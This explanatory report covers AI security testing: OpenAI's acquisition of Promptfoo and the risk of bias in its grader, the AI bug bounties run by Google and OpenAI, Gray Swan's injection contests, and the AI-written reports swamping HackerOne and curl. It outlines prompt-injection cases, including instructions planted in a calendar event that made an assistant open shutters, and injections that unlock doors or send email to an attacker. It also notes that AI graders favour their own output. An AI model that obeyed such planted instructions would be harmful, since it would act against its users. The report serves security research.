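The open-source project has stayed active. Promptfoo announced on 16 March that it had joined OpenAI and would keep the MIT licence. Its repository showed 8,187 commits (saved changes to the code) soon after the deal, and Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects, counted 8,907 in June. Later releases added support for Claude Opus 4.7, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Cankurt's review *Promptfoo*, updated in November 2026, lists 394 contributors, compared with the 248 that The Next Web reported in March. The review still calls the project's future unclear.

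In June, OpenAI also told users of Evals, its product for measuring how well an AI application works, to move to Promptfoo because it would shut Evals down on 30 November. Having some of its own customers depend on Promptfoo gives OpenAI a practical reason to maintain the free version, at least for now.

### How many people use it

Reports of the deal gave very different user numbers, mostly because they counted different things at different times. The founders, Webster and D'Angelo, gave their figures in the announcement, *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*. The Next Web repeated older figures from the 2025 funding round.

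| Figure | What it counts | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 350,000 developers | Everyone who has ever used the tool | March 2026 | Webster and D'Angelo |
| 130,000 developers | People active each month | March 2026 | Webster and D'Angelo |
| More than 125,000 developers | Users of the open-source tool | July 2025 | The Next Web |
| More than 25% of the Fortune 500 | Large US companies where some team relies on the tool | March 2026 | Webster and D'Angelo |
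| More than 30 Fortune 500 companies | Companies running the enterprise version | July 2025 | The Next Web |

The developer counts are consistent if the total nearly tripled in eight months. Futurum's *OpenAI Acquires Promptfoo, Gaining 25% Foothold in Fortune 500 Enterprises* gives another figure of over 150,000 open-source users, which may date from sometime during those eight months.

A quarter of the Fortune 500 is 125 companies, about four times the number that ran the enterprise version in 2025. Growth may explain some of that gap, but much of it probably comes from companies where one team downloaded the free tool. A company counts toward the 25% even if only one team tests one chatbot, so the figure is weak evidence of how much of their LLM software these companies test. It also excludes small deployers.

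### The purchases by security companies

Large security companies had been buying AI security start-ups for more than a year before OpenAI bought Promptfoo. In *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, the research firm Forrester counted eight such deals in 18 months, together worth over $2 billion. Three of them are in the table with Promptfoo.

| Buyer | Company bought | Price | Status of the price |
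|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | $650 million | Not marked as an estimate, but no source given |
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | About $500 million | Marked as an estimate |
| Check Point | Lakera | About $300 million | Approximate, no source given |
| OpenAI | Promptfoo | Unknown | OpenAI did not disclose it |

Forrester does not attribute any of the three prices to the buyer, so none counts as disclosed. It thinks the buyers wanted skilled staff and a finished product, and above all did not want to be the only big security company without something to offer on AI.

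Several kinds of tester remain outside these groups. Penetration-testing firms such as Cobalt, TrustedSec and cirosec still sell tests under their own names, and security staff tend to trust human testers more than purely automated scans. Cankurt suggests the free tools Garak, DeepTeam and PyRIT, but Nvidia makes Garak and Microsoft makes PyRIT, and both companies also develop models.

Some independent organisations test the models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors of its models and safeguards. The programme has rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The assessments do not cover applications built on the models, such as a shop's chatbot.

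### A model developer as the owner

Palo Alto Networks and Check Point make their money from security, so they gain little if one AI developer's model looks safer than another's, whereas OpenAI benefits if its own models look safer. According to The Next Web, Promptfoo's website listed teams at Anthropic and Google among its users, and companies use the tool to compare models before choosing one. TinyFish, an AI vendor, argued in its newsletter that Promptfoo's neutrality "was the product" and pointed out that OpenAI had announced no separation between the open-source project and its own platform. Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* describes buyers' trust as a bigger risk than compatibility, since the tool still works with all the main models.

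The grader could favour OpenAI without anyone intending it. Promptfoo's article on attack success rates gives an example of two systems that each fail 50% of the time. On system A, the grader catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of harmless replies. On system B, those figures are 90% and 30%. The grader is right 80% of the time on both, yet it reports a failure rate of 46% for A and 60% for B. If A ran on an OpenAI model and B on a rival's, a buyer would wrongly conclude that A was safer.

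Differences like these do occur. The same article mentions research that found graders often misread a cautious opening typical of Claude models as harmful, and that language models tend to favour their own output. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a jailbreak that a rule-based grader scored at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT grader scored it at 64% and 36%, reversing the order. Both models are Anthropic's, so the case shows how much a grader can distort a comparison, but not that OpenAI's graders favour OpenAI.

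This risk existed before the deal, because Promptfoo already used an OpenAI model as its default grader. The purchase changed the owner's incentive to find and correct such a bias.

Because Promptfoo's code is open, outsiders could notice if OpenAI weakened the tests for its own models, and the licence would let them continue from an earlier version. TinyFish counters that moving the hundreds of contributors and the corporate users would be much harder than copying the code. Neglect would also be harder to spot than sabotage. OpenAI could keep all the existing tests but put its best new attacks into the managed service first.

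Customers also run the tests themselves. Promptfoo says that ordinary evaluations run on the user's machine, apart from calls to the user's chosen model. Red-team scans rely more on remote services, and Promptfoo's *Red Team Troubleshooting Guide* explains what data leaves the machine and how to configure remote generation of attacks. A customer who doubts the verdicts can still regrade the saved replies with another company's model and read a sample by hand, much as Wan and colleagues advise. Going by the costs for Garak, regrading would cost a few dollars. Gaps in the tests are harder to find than a biased grader, because attacks the tool never tried leave no replies to regrade.

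The strongest argument for the deal is that bundling will lead some companies to test agents they would otherwise have released untested. Sacra's *Bundling Threatens Independent AI Security* observes that the hardest part of selling software to a large company is often getting through legal review, supplier checks and budget approval. A company that already uses Frontier or Cisco's security products can skip much of that. OpenAI also has a reason to make the tests work, since a hijacked agent on Frontier would embarrass OpenAI as well as its customer.

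But open code does not protect the customers who gain from bundling. A Frontier customer relies on OpenAI to choose the attacks, grade the replies and write the report on agents that run on OpenAI's own platform. That may be much better than no test, but it is close to a supplier checking its own product. The kettle shop is unlikely to buy an enterprise agent platform, but it could use the free tool if someone there has time to write a careful purpose statement and read the flagged replies.

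## Bug bounties run by AI developers: Google and OpenAI

Google and OpenAI both run bug bounties for their own AI products. A bounty draws on whatever attacks outsiders think up, while a scanner such as Promptfoo sends only those that its plugins and strategies can produce. Each company pays the bounties, writes the rules and judges the reports itself.

### What Google pays for

Google has run bug bounties, which it calls Vulnerability Reward Programs, since 2010. In October 2023 it extended its programme for reporting abuse of its products to cover generative AI. It excluded flaws it already knew about and harmful uses that other tools already allowed, such as getting a model to answer a dangerous question when the answer was already online (Google, 2023).

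Researchers found Google's rules confusing. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes two Google security managers admitting that the scope "wasn't always clear". In October 2025, Google moved AI flaws into a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, a flaw belongs in the program if interaction with a generative AI system is an integral part of it.

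The reward depends on the product and on what the attacker can do. Google's flagship tier covers the Gemini apps and the AI features in Search and core office products such as Gmail and Calendar. The standard tier includes AI Studio, where developers try out Google's models, and Jules, a coding agent. Most other AI features are in a third tier. The table lists the highest base reward for each type of flaw.

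| Type of flaw | What the attacker does | Flagship products | Lower tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Changes a victim's account or data | $20,000 | $15,000 (standard), $10,000 (other) |
| Sensitive data exfiltration | Extracts private information without the user's approval | $15,000 | $15,000 (standard), $10,000 (other) |
| Phishing enablement | Plants lasting web code on a Google site where other users will see it | $5,000 | Less |
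| Model theft | Copies a model's confidential parameters | $5,000 | Less |
| Context manipulation | Makes lasting changes to a victim's AI environment | $5,000 | Less |
| Access control bypass | Gets past limits on who can reach what | Under $5,000 | Less |
| Unauthorised product use | Turns on features without permission | Under $5,000 | Less |
| Cross-user denial of service | Persistently stops the product working for someone else | Under $5,000 | $100 (standard) |

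Google's top reward is $20,000, and bonuses for a well-written or novel report can raise it to $30,000. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists the five-figure rewards. Rewards for phishing and model theft are limited to $5,000, according to McDade (2025) in *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*, and Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000* adds context manipulation to this group. The lowest reward is $100, according to Miliani (2025) in *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program*.

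News reports differ on whether Google's bounty program covers prompt injection. SecurityWeek lists it as out of scope, while heise online's *AI bug bounty programme pays up to 30,000 US dollars per bug* lists it as eligible if the victim cannot see the injection and it changes the victim's account. Both can be right if Google pays for the effect of an injection and not for the injection itself, in which case merely making Gemini answer in rhyme would earn nothing. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to 30K* gives two of Google's examples, an injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and one that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker.

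Researchers had disclosed a similar attack on a released product before the new programme began. They put instructions into a Google Calendar event, and Google's assistant followed them, opening smart shutters and turning off the lights. Google now cites the attack as an example of a rogue action.

Blocking the assistant from the calendar would have stopped the attack, but the assistant couldn't then tell users what they had planned. A more practical fix, like the limits on the kettle shop's refunds, would be for ordinary code to require the user's confirmation before opening the shutters. Google says little about such fixes in its bounty summaries. In its review of 2024, it names two published attacks on its AI products but doesn't describe how it fixed either.

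### Why jailbreaks earn nothing

Google and OpenAI both exclude ordinary jailbreaks from their standing bounties. Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, give three reasons for Google's decision, including that a jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who typed it, which makes the harm hard to judge. For example, if a customer persuades a chatbot to play a rude pirate, only that customer sees the insults.

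Jailbreaks are also hard to tell apart. Google rewards only the first person to report a flaw, so it has to know when two reports describe the same one. If one researcher submits a prompt that makes the model play a rude pirate and another submits one that makes it play a rude parrot, Google's decision on whether they count as the same flaw will seem unfair to somebody. Finally, a model may have an unlimited number of jailbreaks, so Google could keep paying for new ones without making the model much safer.

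The argument about sessions is the weakest of these. If a jailbreak gets a model to explain how to make a biological weapon, the people at risk are outside the conversation. The other two arguments hold no matter how serious the content is.

Brown and Jaycox also say that, for every kind of AI flaw, Google's staff sometimes cannot reproduce a report even when it comes with a clear video. The model may have changed, or the attack may work only occasionally. Staff cannot tell whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the attack works "about once every hundred times". If it works 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, they would need 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

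In 2024, Google planned to give some researchers grants to study jailbreaks and to look for ways of classifying them and removing duplicates. Its new programme of October 2025 still excluded jailbreaks. Google now tells people to report them through the feedback buttons in its products and to include details of the model and the context. Those details should make reports easier to reproduce, but Google pays no bounty for reports made this way.

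### OpenAI's two bounties

OpenAI opened its security bounty in 2023 with a top reward of $20,000. It asked researchers to submit problems with the model's behaviour through a separate form because "they are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to a statement quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. The company raised the top reward to $100,000 in March 2025, as SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities* reported.

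OpenAI's security bounty pays for flaws such as those that let users reach data or features beyond their permissions. On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a safety bounty for risks that do not meet the definition of a security vulnerability. Its main category is indirect prompt injection that hijacks an AI agent into taking a harmful action or leaking the user's private information. The safety bounty also covers agents that perform forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, leaks of proprietary information about the models' reasoning, and ways around account bans. Staff can move reports between the two bounties.

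OpenAI addresses the reproduction problem by requiring a hijack to work at least half the time. If an attack just meets that threshold, five attempts give a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once. The rule makes triage much less work than it would be for Google's one-in-a-hundred flaws, but it excludes some dangerous attacks. For example, a hijack that works 20% of the time would not qualify, even though it would hijack about 200 agents if 1,000 of them read a page containing it.

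The safety bounty excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information easily found with a search engine. OpenAI says it may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and OpenAI can take a specific step to fix them. It also runs occasional private bounties, which researchers must apply to join, on particular harms, including biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.

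The safety bounty pays up to $7,500, according to Quinn, a reporter at the technology site Digit. In November 2026, OpenAI raised the security bounty's reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws, more than quadrupling their midpoints on average, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). A critical flaw in a core product, such as ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex or the API, can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000.

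Exceptional critical flaws can still earn a base reward of $100,000, and new bonuses can bring the total to $172,000. OpenAI multiplies the base reward for high-quality reports, such as those with a reliable demonstration of the flaw, and gives larger bonuses to researchers in the higher tiers of its five-tier loyalty scheme. The company also applied the new rates to reports still awaiting a reward and offered to pay the difference on any it had rewarded in the previous 30 days.

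Both companies pay more for the worst conventional flaws than for the worst AI flaws. Google's main bounty paid up to $151,515 in 2024, about five times the $30,000 maximum for an AI flaw. The difference may be reasonable, since a flaw in a company's servers could expose every customer at once, while a prompt injection usually requires each victim's agent to read the attacker's text. But it also gives researchers who can find both kinds of flaw a reason to look for conventional ones.

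### What Google's money has bought

Google received about 150 AI reports early in its programme and paid about $55,000 for them. One in six (about 25) led to improvements, which Brown and Jaycox say is close to the rate for Google's bounties as a whole. This rate cannot be compared with the 38.4% of serious LLM findings that Cobalt's customers fixed, because Cobalt counts only flaws its testers have confirmed, while Google's total includes reports that turned out to be worthless.

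Google pays far more per report at live events for selected researchers. One event on LLM products produced 35 reports and more than $87,000 in rewards. According to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, the company's first event devoted to AI, held in Tokyo in April 2025, produced over 70 reports and more than $400,000 in rewards. That is about $5,700 per report, compared with about $370 in the early programme. Google invited the Tokyo researchers, so it presumably received fewer worthless reports and more serious ones.

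TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* reports that the AI programme paid $350,000. That sum does not include the Tokyo figure, because the programme began in October, six months after the Tokyo event. Together, the two sums come to at least $750,000.

TechRadar also gives $890,000 as the total for AI flaws, without making clear whether this covers 2025 or the whole period since 2023. The amounts that Google has announced since 2023 add up to almost exactly that:

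| Rewards for AI flaws | Amount |
|---|---|
| Early programme, from October 2023 | $55,000 |
| Live event on LLM products | $87,000 |
| Tokyo event, April 2025 | $400,000 |
| AI programme, from October 2025 | $350,000 |
| Total | $892,000 |

The match suggests that the $890,000 is a running total since 2023, but it could be partly coincidence, because several of the amounts are minimums and the list leaves out any ordinary AI reports from the first nine months of 2025. If the $890,000 was for 2025 alone, those reports and later events would account for the remaining $140,000. Either way, reports of AI flaws accounted for about 4% to 5% of the $17.1 million that Google paid in 2025.

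In October 2025 Google said it had paid more than $430,000 for AI flaws to date, but the Tokyo event and the early programme had together already cost about $455,000. The lower figure may leave out some of the event money.

### Whether higher rewards bring better reports

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on the effects of raising rewards, using Google's own records of a July 2024 increase in its main bounty. The maximum reward for flaws in the most sensitive systems, known as Tier 0, rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards in the lowest tier stayed the same. Most of the study's researchers work at Google, and the data are not public.

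They counted 957 distinct flaws that 487 people reported between January 2023 and December 2024. For comparison, they used 367 flaws from two Google bounties whose rewards had not changed. They first compared the average number of flaws per month before and after the increase. They then fitted one straight line to the monthly counts before July 2024 and another to the counts afterwards, and measured the gap between the lines in July. If nothing else changed that month, the gap is an estimate of the effect of the higher rewards.

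Google received reports of about 13 more flaws per month after the increase, a rise of 37%. The gap between the lines was about 10 flaws, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 8 fewer to 28 more, so the result does not establish that higher rewards increased the total. The evidence is stronger for Tier 0, where the monthly average rose by three and the gap was 2.3. A gap that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The two comparison bounties had no significant increase in any type of flaw.

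Wang and colleagues also calculated elasticities, the percentage change in the number of flaws divided by the percentage change in the average reward Google paid per flaw. An elasticity of 1 would mean that doubling the reward doubles the number of flaws.

| Type of flaw | Flaws per month, before and after | Average reward, before and after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical severity | 9.88 → 15.33 | $2,292 → $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
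| Exceptional report quality | 1.50 → 4.67 | $5,064 → $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |

For Tier 0 flaws, the elasticity was 7.24, with an interval from 2.20 to 32.44. Researchers evidently responded strongly there, but the estimate is too imprecise for setting a price.

The figures in the table also imply that each additional high or critical flaw cost Google roughly $17,000. Its monthly bill for these flaws rose from about $22,600 to about $115,900, and it received 5.45 more of them a month. The cost per extra flaw was more than twice the average reward because Google also paid the higher rate for flaws it would have received anyway. The same calculation for reports of exceptional quality gives about $17,000 too. That amount could still be cheap for a flaw that would have exposed millions of accounts.

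The number of newcomers per month stayed about the same. The additional high-value flaws came from existing researchers who changed what they looked for and from a small group of very productive new ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of the new researchers may have moved from other companies' bounties, in which case those companies lost some of the work that Google gained.

Other events may have contributed to the increase. Google held live hacking events in August and October 2024, and launched a separate bounty for its cloud products at the October event. Wang and colleagues got similar results after removing all the cloud flaws, which addresses the possible effect of the cloud bounty but not that of the hacking events.

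The study does not measure how rewards affect the number of AI flaws reported, because Google then handled AI reports under its abuse programme, which was one of the comparison bounties. If researchers responded to OpenAI's November increase as Google's did, quadrupling rewards would raise the number of serious flaws reported by about 70%. This is a loose guess, particularly because the study's data end before the surge in AI-assisted reports. That surge led Google to cut its standard Chrome rewards, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million*.

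### Gray Swan's prize contests

Prize contests can pay for attacks that do not fit a standing bounty. Gray Swan, a security start-up in Pittsburgh, has run them since September 2024 on a platform called Arena, where people compete to make AI models break their rules. Its largest contest so far ran from 20 October to 2 November 2026 and offered $300,000 for indirect prompt injections against AI agents. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the AI developer Reflection AI provided the money, according to Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

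Gray Swan builds simulated environments for the attacks and monitors what the agents do in them. It can therefore decide in advance what counts as success and does not have to reconstruct what happened from a submitter's video. The sponsors also know the maximum cost from the start, because the prize fund stays at $300,000 even if contestants find 1,000 variations on one trick.

The contests also give a rough idea of how models have improved. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in 2024 open models from Chinese developers could often be broken within minutes, while those from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, though usually no more than about a day. Models have since become much harder to break. Attacking an agent also takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot, and Fredrikson says fewer people are now able and willing to do it. The best performer on the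 original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. About 15,000 people belong to the community's chat server, but Fredrikson says the community would be shrinking if the company did not work to keep members interested.

Gray Swan also tests models before release for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of which are among the contest's four sponsors. Participants in its private contests for AI developers sign non-disclosure agreements, and some of these contests use models without their usual safeguards. Even a public contest tests models in environments Gray Swan built, so the kettle shop would learn something about the model it rents but not whether its own lookup tool can edit orders.

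### Who controls scope and disclosure

A company that runs its own bounty has a conflict of interest. It can leave awkward flaws out of scope, rate a report as less serious than it is, or reject the report as already known, a claim outsiders usually cannot check. Google's own reviewers make the final decision on its rewards. A researcher who disagrees can publish the flaw, but will lose the payment by publishing too soon.

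Google's disclosure policy is fairly permissive. To earn a reward, researchers must give the company reasonable notice and time to fix a flaw, but Brown and Jaycox say it does not try to control what researchers publish afterwards: "we buy bugs, not silence". Gray Swan's private contests are more restrictive, because their non-disclosure agreements can keep results from the public even after a fix.

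The companies reply that they cannot set a price for an open-ended report about a model's behaviour or reliably verify it. Someone has to decide whether the output is harmful, whether the attack is new and whether the problem can be fixed. A bounty for every offensive sentence would attract many reports and give engineers little to fix.

This is a good argument against paying for all jailbreaks, but OpenAI's private bounties and Gray Swan's contests show that companies can pay for some of them. The organizers name a harm, choose a target and decide beforehand what counts as success. OpenAI could presumably do the same in public for other serious harms. It may have good reason to keep the biological campaigns private, because the reports could contain dangerous information, but outsiders then have to rely on OpenAI to say what the researchers found.

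Companies can also accept a report without offering to pay for it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and those who did often struggled to work out which one to use. At OpenAI, more than one channel may cover the same problem. Google accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack in its bounty but sends content violations elsewhere.

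Reporting forms vary widely in length. OpenAI's bounty form has seven fields, while the one for MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI, has 53. A short form encourages people to report, but most forms record only the model's name and omit details such as its version and whether the person used the website or the API. Google's staff need those details when they cannot reproduce an attack.

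Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the same attack probably works on several models. Someone who finds such an attack has to report it to each company separately, and any company they don't tell may remain vulnerable.

The proposed solution, also called FLARE-AI, is a free tool for reporting any kind of AI flaw. Users first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to possess as evidence. The tool directs anyone reporting such material to the proper authorities. Other users fill in at least six fields and can then send the report to several developers, security agencies and public databases at once, or download it and send it themselves.

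A tool like this would weaken a developer's control over information, because the developer would no longer be the only recipient of a report. It would not make the developer pay for the report or fix the flaw, and somebody would still have to reproduce the attack. Longpre and colleagues have tried early versions with security researchers, who used them to report real flaws they had already found, but they have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs. Most of the recipients the tool offers are organisations that already deal with AI flaws, so someone who hijacked the kettle shop's chatbot would probably still have to find an email address for the shop and rely on a member of staff to understand the message.

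## Bug bounties for other companies: HackerOne and the flood of AI-written reports

Google and OpenAI have security staff who can write a bounty's rules and check the reports. Most other companies that want a bounty hire a platform to help run it. One is HackerOne, a San Francisco company whose customers include Goldman Sachs, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense.

### What HackerOne sells

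HackerOne hosts a page where the customer lists the systems researchers may attack and the rewards on offer. It then receives the reports, helps triage them, settles disputes and pays the researchers. According to *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026), customers of such platforms set the scope and rewards, while the platform makes the rules on who may submit reports. A public programme is open to anyone who meets those rules, and a private one only to invited researchers. HackerOne also sells AI red teaming and short contests for testing new releases.

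Customers also get access to researchers they would struggle to find alone, though few specialise in AI. In the researcher survey for HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025), 96% of respondents tested web applications and 19% tested AI or LLMs, up from 9% a year earlier. Programmes with fewer than five systems in scope received fewer valid reports, so a shop that included only its chatbot might not get much attention from researchers.

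HackerOne's customers pay for the platform as well as the bounties, and the company's marketing allows a rough estimate of how much. It claims that customers avoided $3 billion in losses in the year to June 2025, or $15 for every dollar they invested in HackerOne. That implies they invested about $200 million. Bounties and bonuses came to $81 million, which leaves about $119 million for everything else, or roughly $1.50 for each dollar of bounties. Customers probably spent some of that on penetration tests and other products. The $3 billion comes from a model that uses average breach costs, so it is a poor guide to what any one customer saved.

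The customer's own staff also have to deal with the reports that get through. Elastic, a software company that uses HackerOne, gives unusually detailed figures in *Agents vs. agents*. It received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, and a senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical one. At that rate, the reports would take between 700 and 1,400 hours, about one engineer's working time for the half-year.

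Elastic therefore built an AI system that analyses each report for roughly $2 and leaves the final decision to a person. The system's decisions matched the engineers' on 85% of 764 past reports. However, it rejects about 70% of reports, and if the engineers reject a similar share, rejecting every report would match their decisions about 70% of the time. During tuning on a sample of 300 reports, the system's precision reached 68%, so the engineers had rejected about a third of the reports it would have accepted.

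### How fast AI reports are growing

In the year to June 2025, HackerOne counted 1,121 programmes that had AI in scope or had received a valid report of an AI problem, an increase of 270%. Valid reports of AI problems rose by 210%, and valid reports of prompt injection by 540%. Security flaws accounted for about two-thirds of the growth in reports of AI problems, and safety problems, such as harmful output, for one-third.

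HackerOne gives no base counts for the 540% increase in prompt injection reports, so the number could have risen from 5 to 32 or from 500 to 3,200. Thirty-two would be a tiny share of the 84,900 valid reports the platform received that year.

The number of programmes is more informative because HackerOne gives both the total and the growth rate, so the earlier total must have been about 303. Programmes with AI grew 3.7-fold while valid AI reports grew 3.1-fold, so the average number of valid AI reports per programme fell by about 16%. Much of the growth in reports probably came from customers adding AI to their programmes, so it doesn't show that AI products became less secure. Total rewards for AI flaws rose by 339%, or about 42% per valid report.

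The newer edition, *Security Research Report* (HackerOne, 2026), gives growth over two years instead of one. *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026) adds the change in the number of programmes.

| Measure | Growth over one year, 2025 edition | Growth over two years, 2026 figures | Implied growth in the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid AI reports | 210% | 222% | 4% |
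| Programmes with AI | 270% | About 100% | −46% |

HackerOne probably changed what it counts, since it is hard to believe that nearly half of these programmes dropped AI in a year when companies were releasing more AI products. The 2025 total included programmes that had merely received a valid AI report, but the newer one seems to include only those with AI in scope. The report counts may have changed in a similar way.

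System prompt leakage is the fastest-growing type in the 2026 edition, up 557%, but it was not a category in the 2025 edition's chart. If researchers previously filed such reports under other headings, the new category would have started from a very small base.

### Where the bounty money goes

HackerOne's programmes paid $81 million in the year to June 2025, an average of about $42,000 each. Dividing the total by the average gives about 1,930 programmes, close to the "more than 1,950" that HackerOne publishes. HackerOne also publishes what the largest programmes paid, and the remaining figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

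| Programmes | Number | Total bounties | Average per programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest | 10 | $21.6 million | $2.16 million |
| Next 90 | 90 | $29.8 million | $331,000 |
| All others | About 1,850 | $29.6 million | $16,000 |

The 100 largest programmes, about 5% of the total, paid 63% of the bounty money. At the median rates retailers pay on HackerOne, $16,000 would cover one critical flaw, three high-severity flaws and ten medium-severity ones.

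These figures do not show what small deployers spend. HackerOne breaks down payouts by industry but not by number of staff, and a small private programme may belong to a large bank. The average of $16,000 could include many programmes that paid almost nothing. Some may be disclosure programmes, which accept reports without offering rewards. The totals cover all kinds of software, so the share that went to LLM applications could be tiny.

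The concentration shows that growth in total payouts is weak evidence of wider coverage. If the ten largest programmes had raised their spending by 40%, HackerOne's total would have risen by more than 10% even if no new company had offered a bounty. The platform's other charges probably also make up a larger share of small programmes' spending. Spread evenly, the estimated $119 million in these charges would come to $61,000 per programme, almost four times the average bounty spending of programmes outside the top 100. HackerOne surely charges small customers less than that, but a company with a small bounty budget may still have a large total bill.

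Small companies can benefit from a bug bounty that someone else funds. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) describes a security firm's bounty program that pays a mid-six-figure sum each year for flaws in software related to WordPress, a popular system for building websites. The program helps any shop that uses the affected software, but it would not find a mistake in the shop's own system prompt or an unnecessary permission on its order database.

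### Bounties cut and closed in 2026

AI has made bug reports much easier to write, but someone still has to check them. At curl, a free program for transferring data that is built into phones, cars and servers, a small team had to read a growing number of reports about flaws that did not exist. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but LWN reports that they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. People he banned could open new accounts. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough, and curl ended its bounty on 31 January 2026.

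The rest of HackerOne's customers saw a surge in reports the following month. Lee (2026), in *Navigating the AI Wave*, dates the surge to the release of more advanced models in February and says volume across the industry more than doubled. HackerOne received 130% more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

In May, HackerOne cut payments from the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that uses donations to reward people who find flaws in open-source software. The reward for a critical flaw fell by more than 75%, according to *HackerOne takes an axe to its bug bounty rewards* (Lyons, 2026). At least one researcher who had reported a flaw months earlier received the reduced rate. The fund also stopped supporting new work. Node.js, a widely used system for running web software, had relied on the fund since 2016 and paused its own bounty program after losing the money, according to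 its notice *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

In May, GitHub began requiring a working demonstration of each reported flaw. On 27 July it cut its public rewards by at least half at every level of severity. The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) reports that a critical flaw now earns $10,000 in the public programme, and that the previous reward was $20,000 to $30,000 or more. GitHub kept the old top rate for an invitation-only tier (GitHub, 2026). To qualify, a researcher must have found at least one critical flaw, two of high severity, four of medium or seven of low.

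Cutting rewards can also drive away useful reports. HackerOne examined 68 programmes that cut their bounties by at least 20% between 2018 and 2025. In the 12 weeks after the cut, valid reports fell by an average of 22%, and reports of critical flaws fell by half. HackerOne had no comparison group, so other changes may account for part of the drop. GitHub's invitation-only tier could limit this loss by keeping its best researchers, but a talented newcomer would have to start at the lower rates.

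Google went further in October and stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, says many of the automated submissions were invalid and that Google had warned in March about reports of invented bugs. The pause lasts until the end of the year, with an update due in early 2027, according to BriefTea's *Google paused bug bounty program until year-end due to overwhelming AI reports*.

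Most of these cases involve open-source software, whose code anyone can give to an AI scanner. Lee says several researchers often scan the same code and report the same flaw. The increase has been smaller in HackerOne's private programmes than in its public ones. A company with a private bounty for a chatbot may therefore avoid the largest increases, although researchers can also use AI to send the chatbot thousands of prompts.

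HackerOne now requires an identity check before anyone submits a report to a bounty programme. Its AI agents handle the simplest cases, such as spam and duplicates, which make up close to half of all reports. HackerOne says the agents are at least as accurate as its staff on these cases. If a researcher comments on an automatic closure, a person reviews it.

### Valid reports that nobody has time to fix

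By spring, curl had nearly stopped receiving worthless reports. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg writes that curl returned to HackerOne in March to receive reports, which then arrived at about twice the 2025 rate. Between 15% and 16% were vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI. Many others described real bugs that were not security flaws. Reporters had used AI for almost every report.

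Ending the bounty may have removed the reason to send spam, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Stenberg heard of the same trend from people at more than 25 other projects. Better models probably explain much of the change. Money still seems to matter, since Google was paying for reports in October and complained that many were invalid.

In later posts, collected with *ignore the slop*, Stenberg describes a different problem. Curl was receiving more than one report a day, most of them accurate, and he spent nearly all his working time on them. Every vulnerability found in curl in the last few years has been of low or medium severity, but the team still has to write a patch and an advisory for each.

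Companies with much larger staffs have also fallen behind. HackerOne says the number of valid reports still open across its platform grew by 131% between 2024 and 2026. Over the same two years, the average time to fix a flaw fell from 135 days to 62.

Both can happen at once because the average fix time, like Cobalt's figures, leaves out unfixed flaws. Suppose a company receives 10 valid reports a month and fixes all of them. If reports rise to 20 a month and the company fixes 16, its staff are fixing 60% more flaws than before, but after a year 48 will remain unfixed.

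HackerOne's programmes received 92,194 valid reports in the year to June 2026, only 9% more than the year before, even though submissions had surged since February. Unless many valid reports were still waiting for triage, most of the extra submissions must have been duplicates or worthless.

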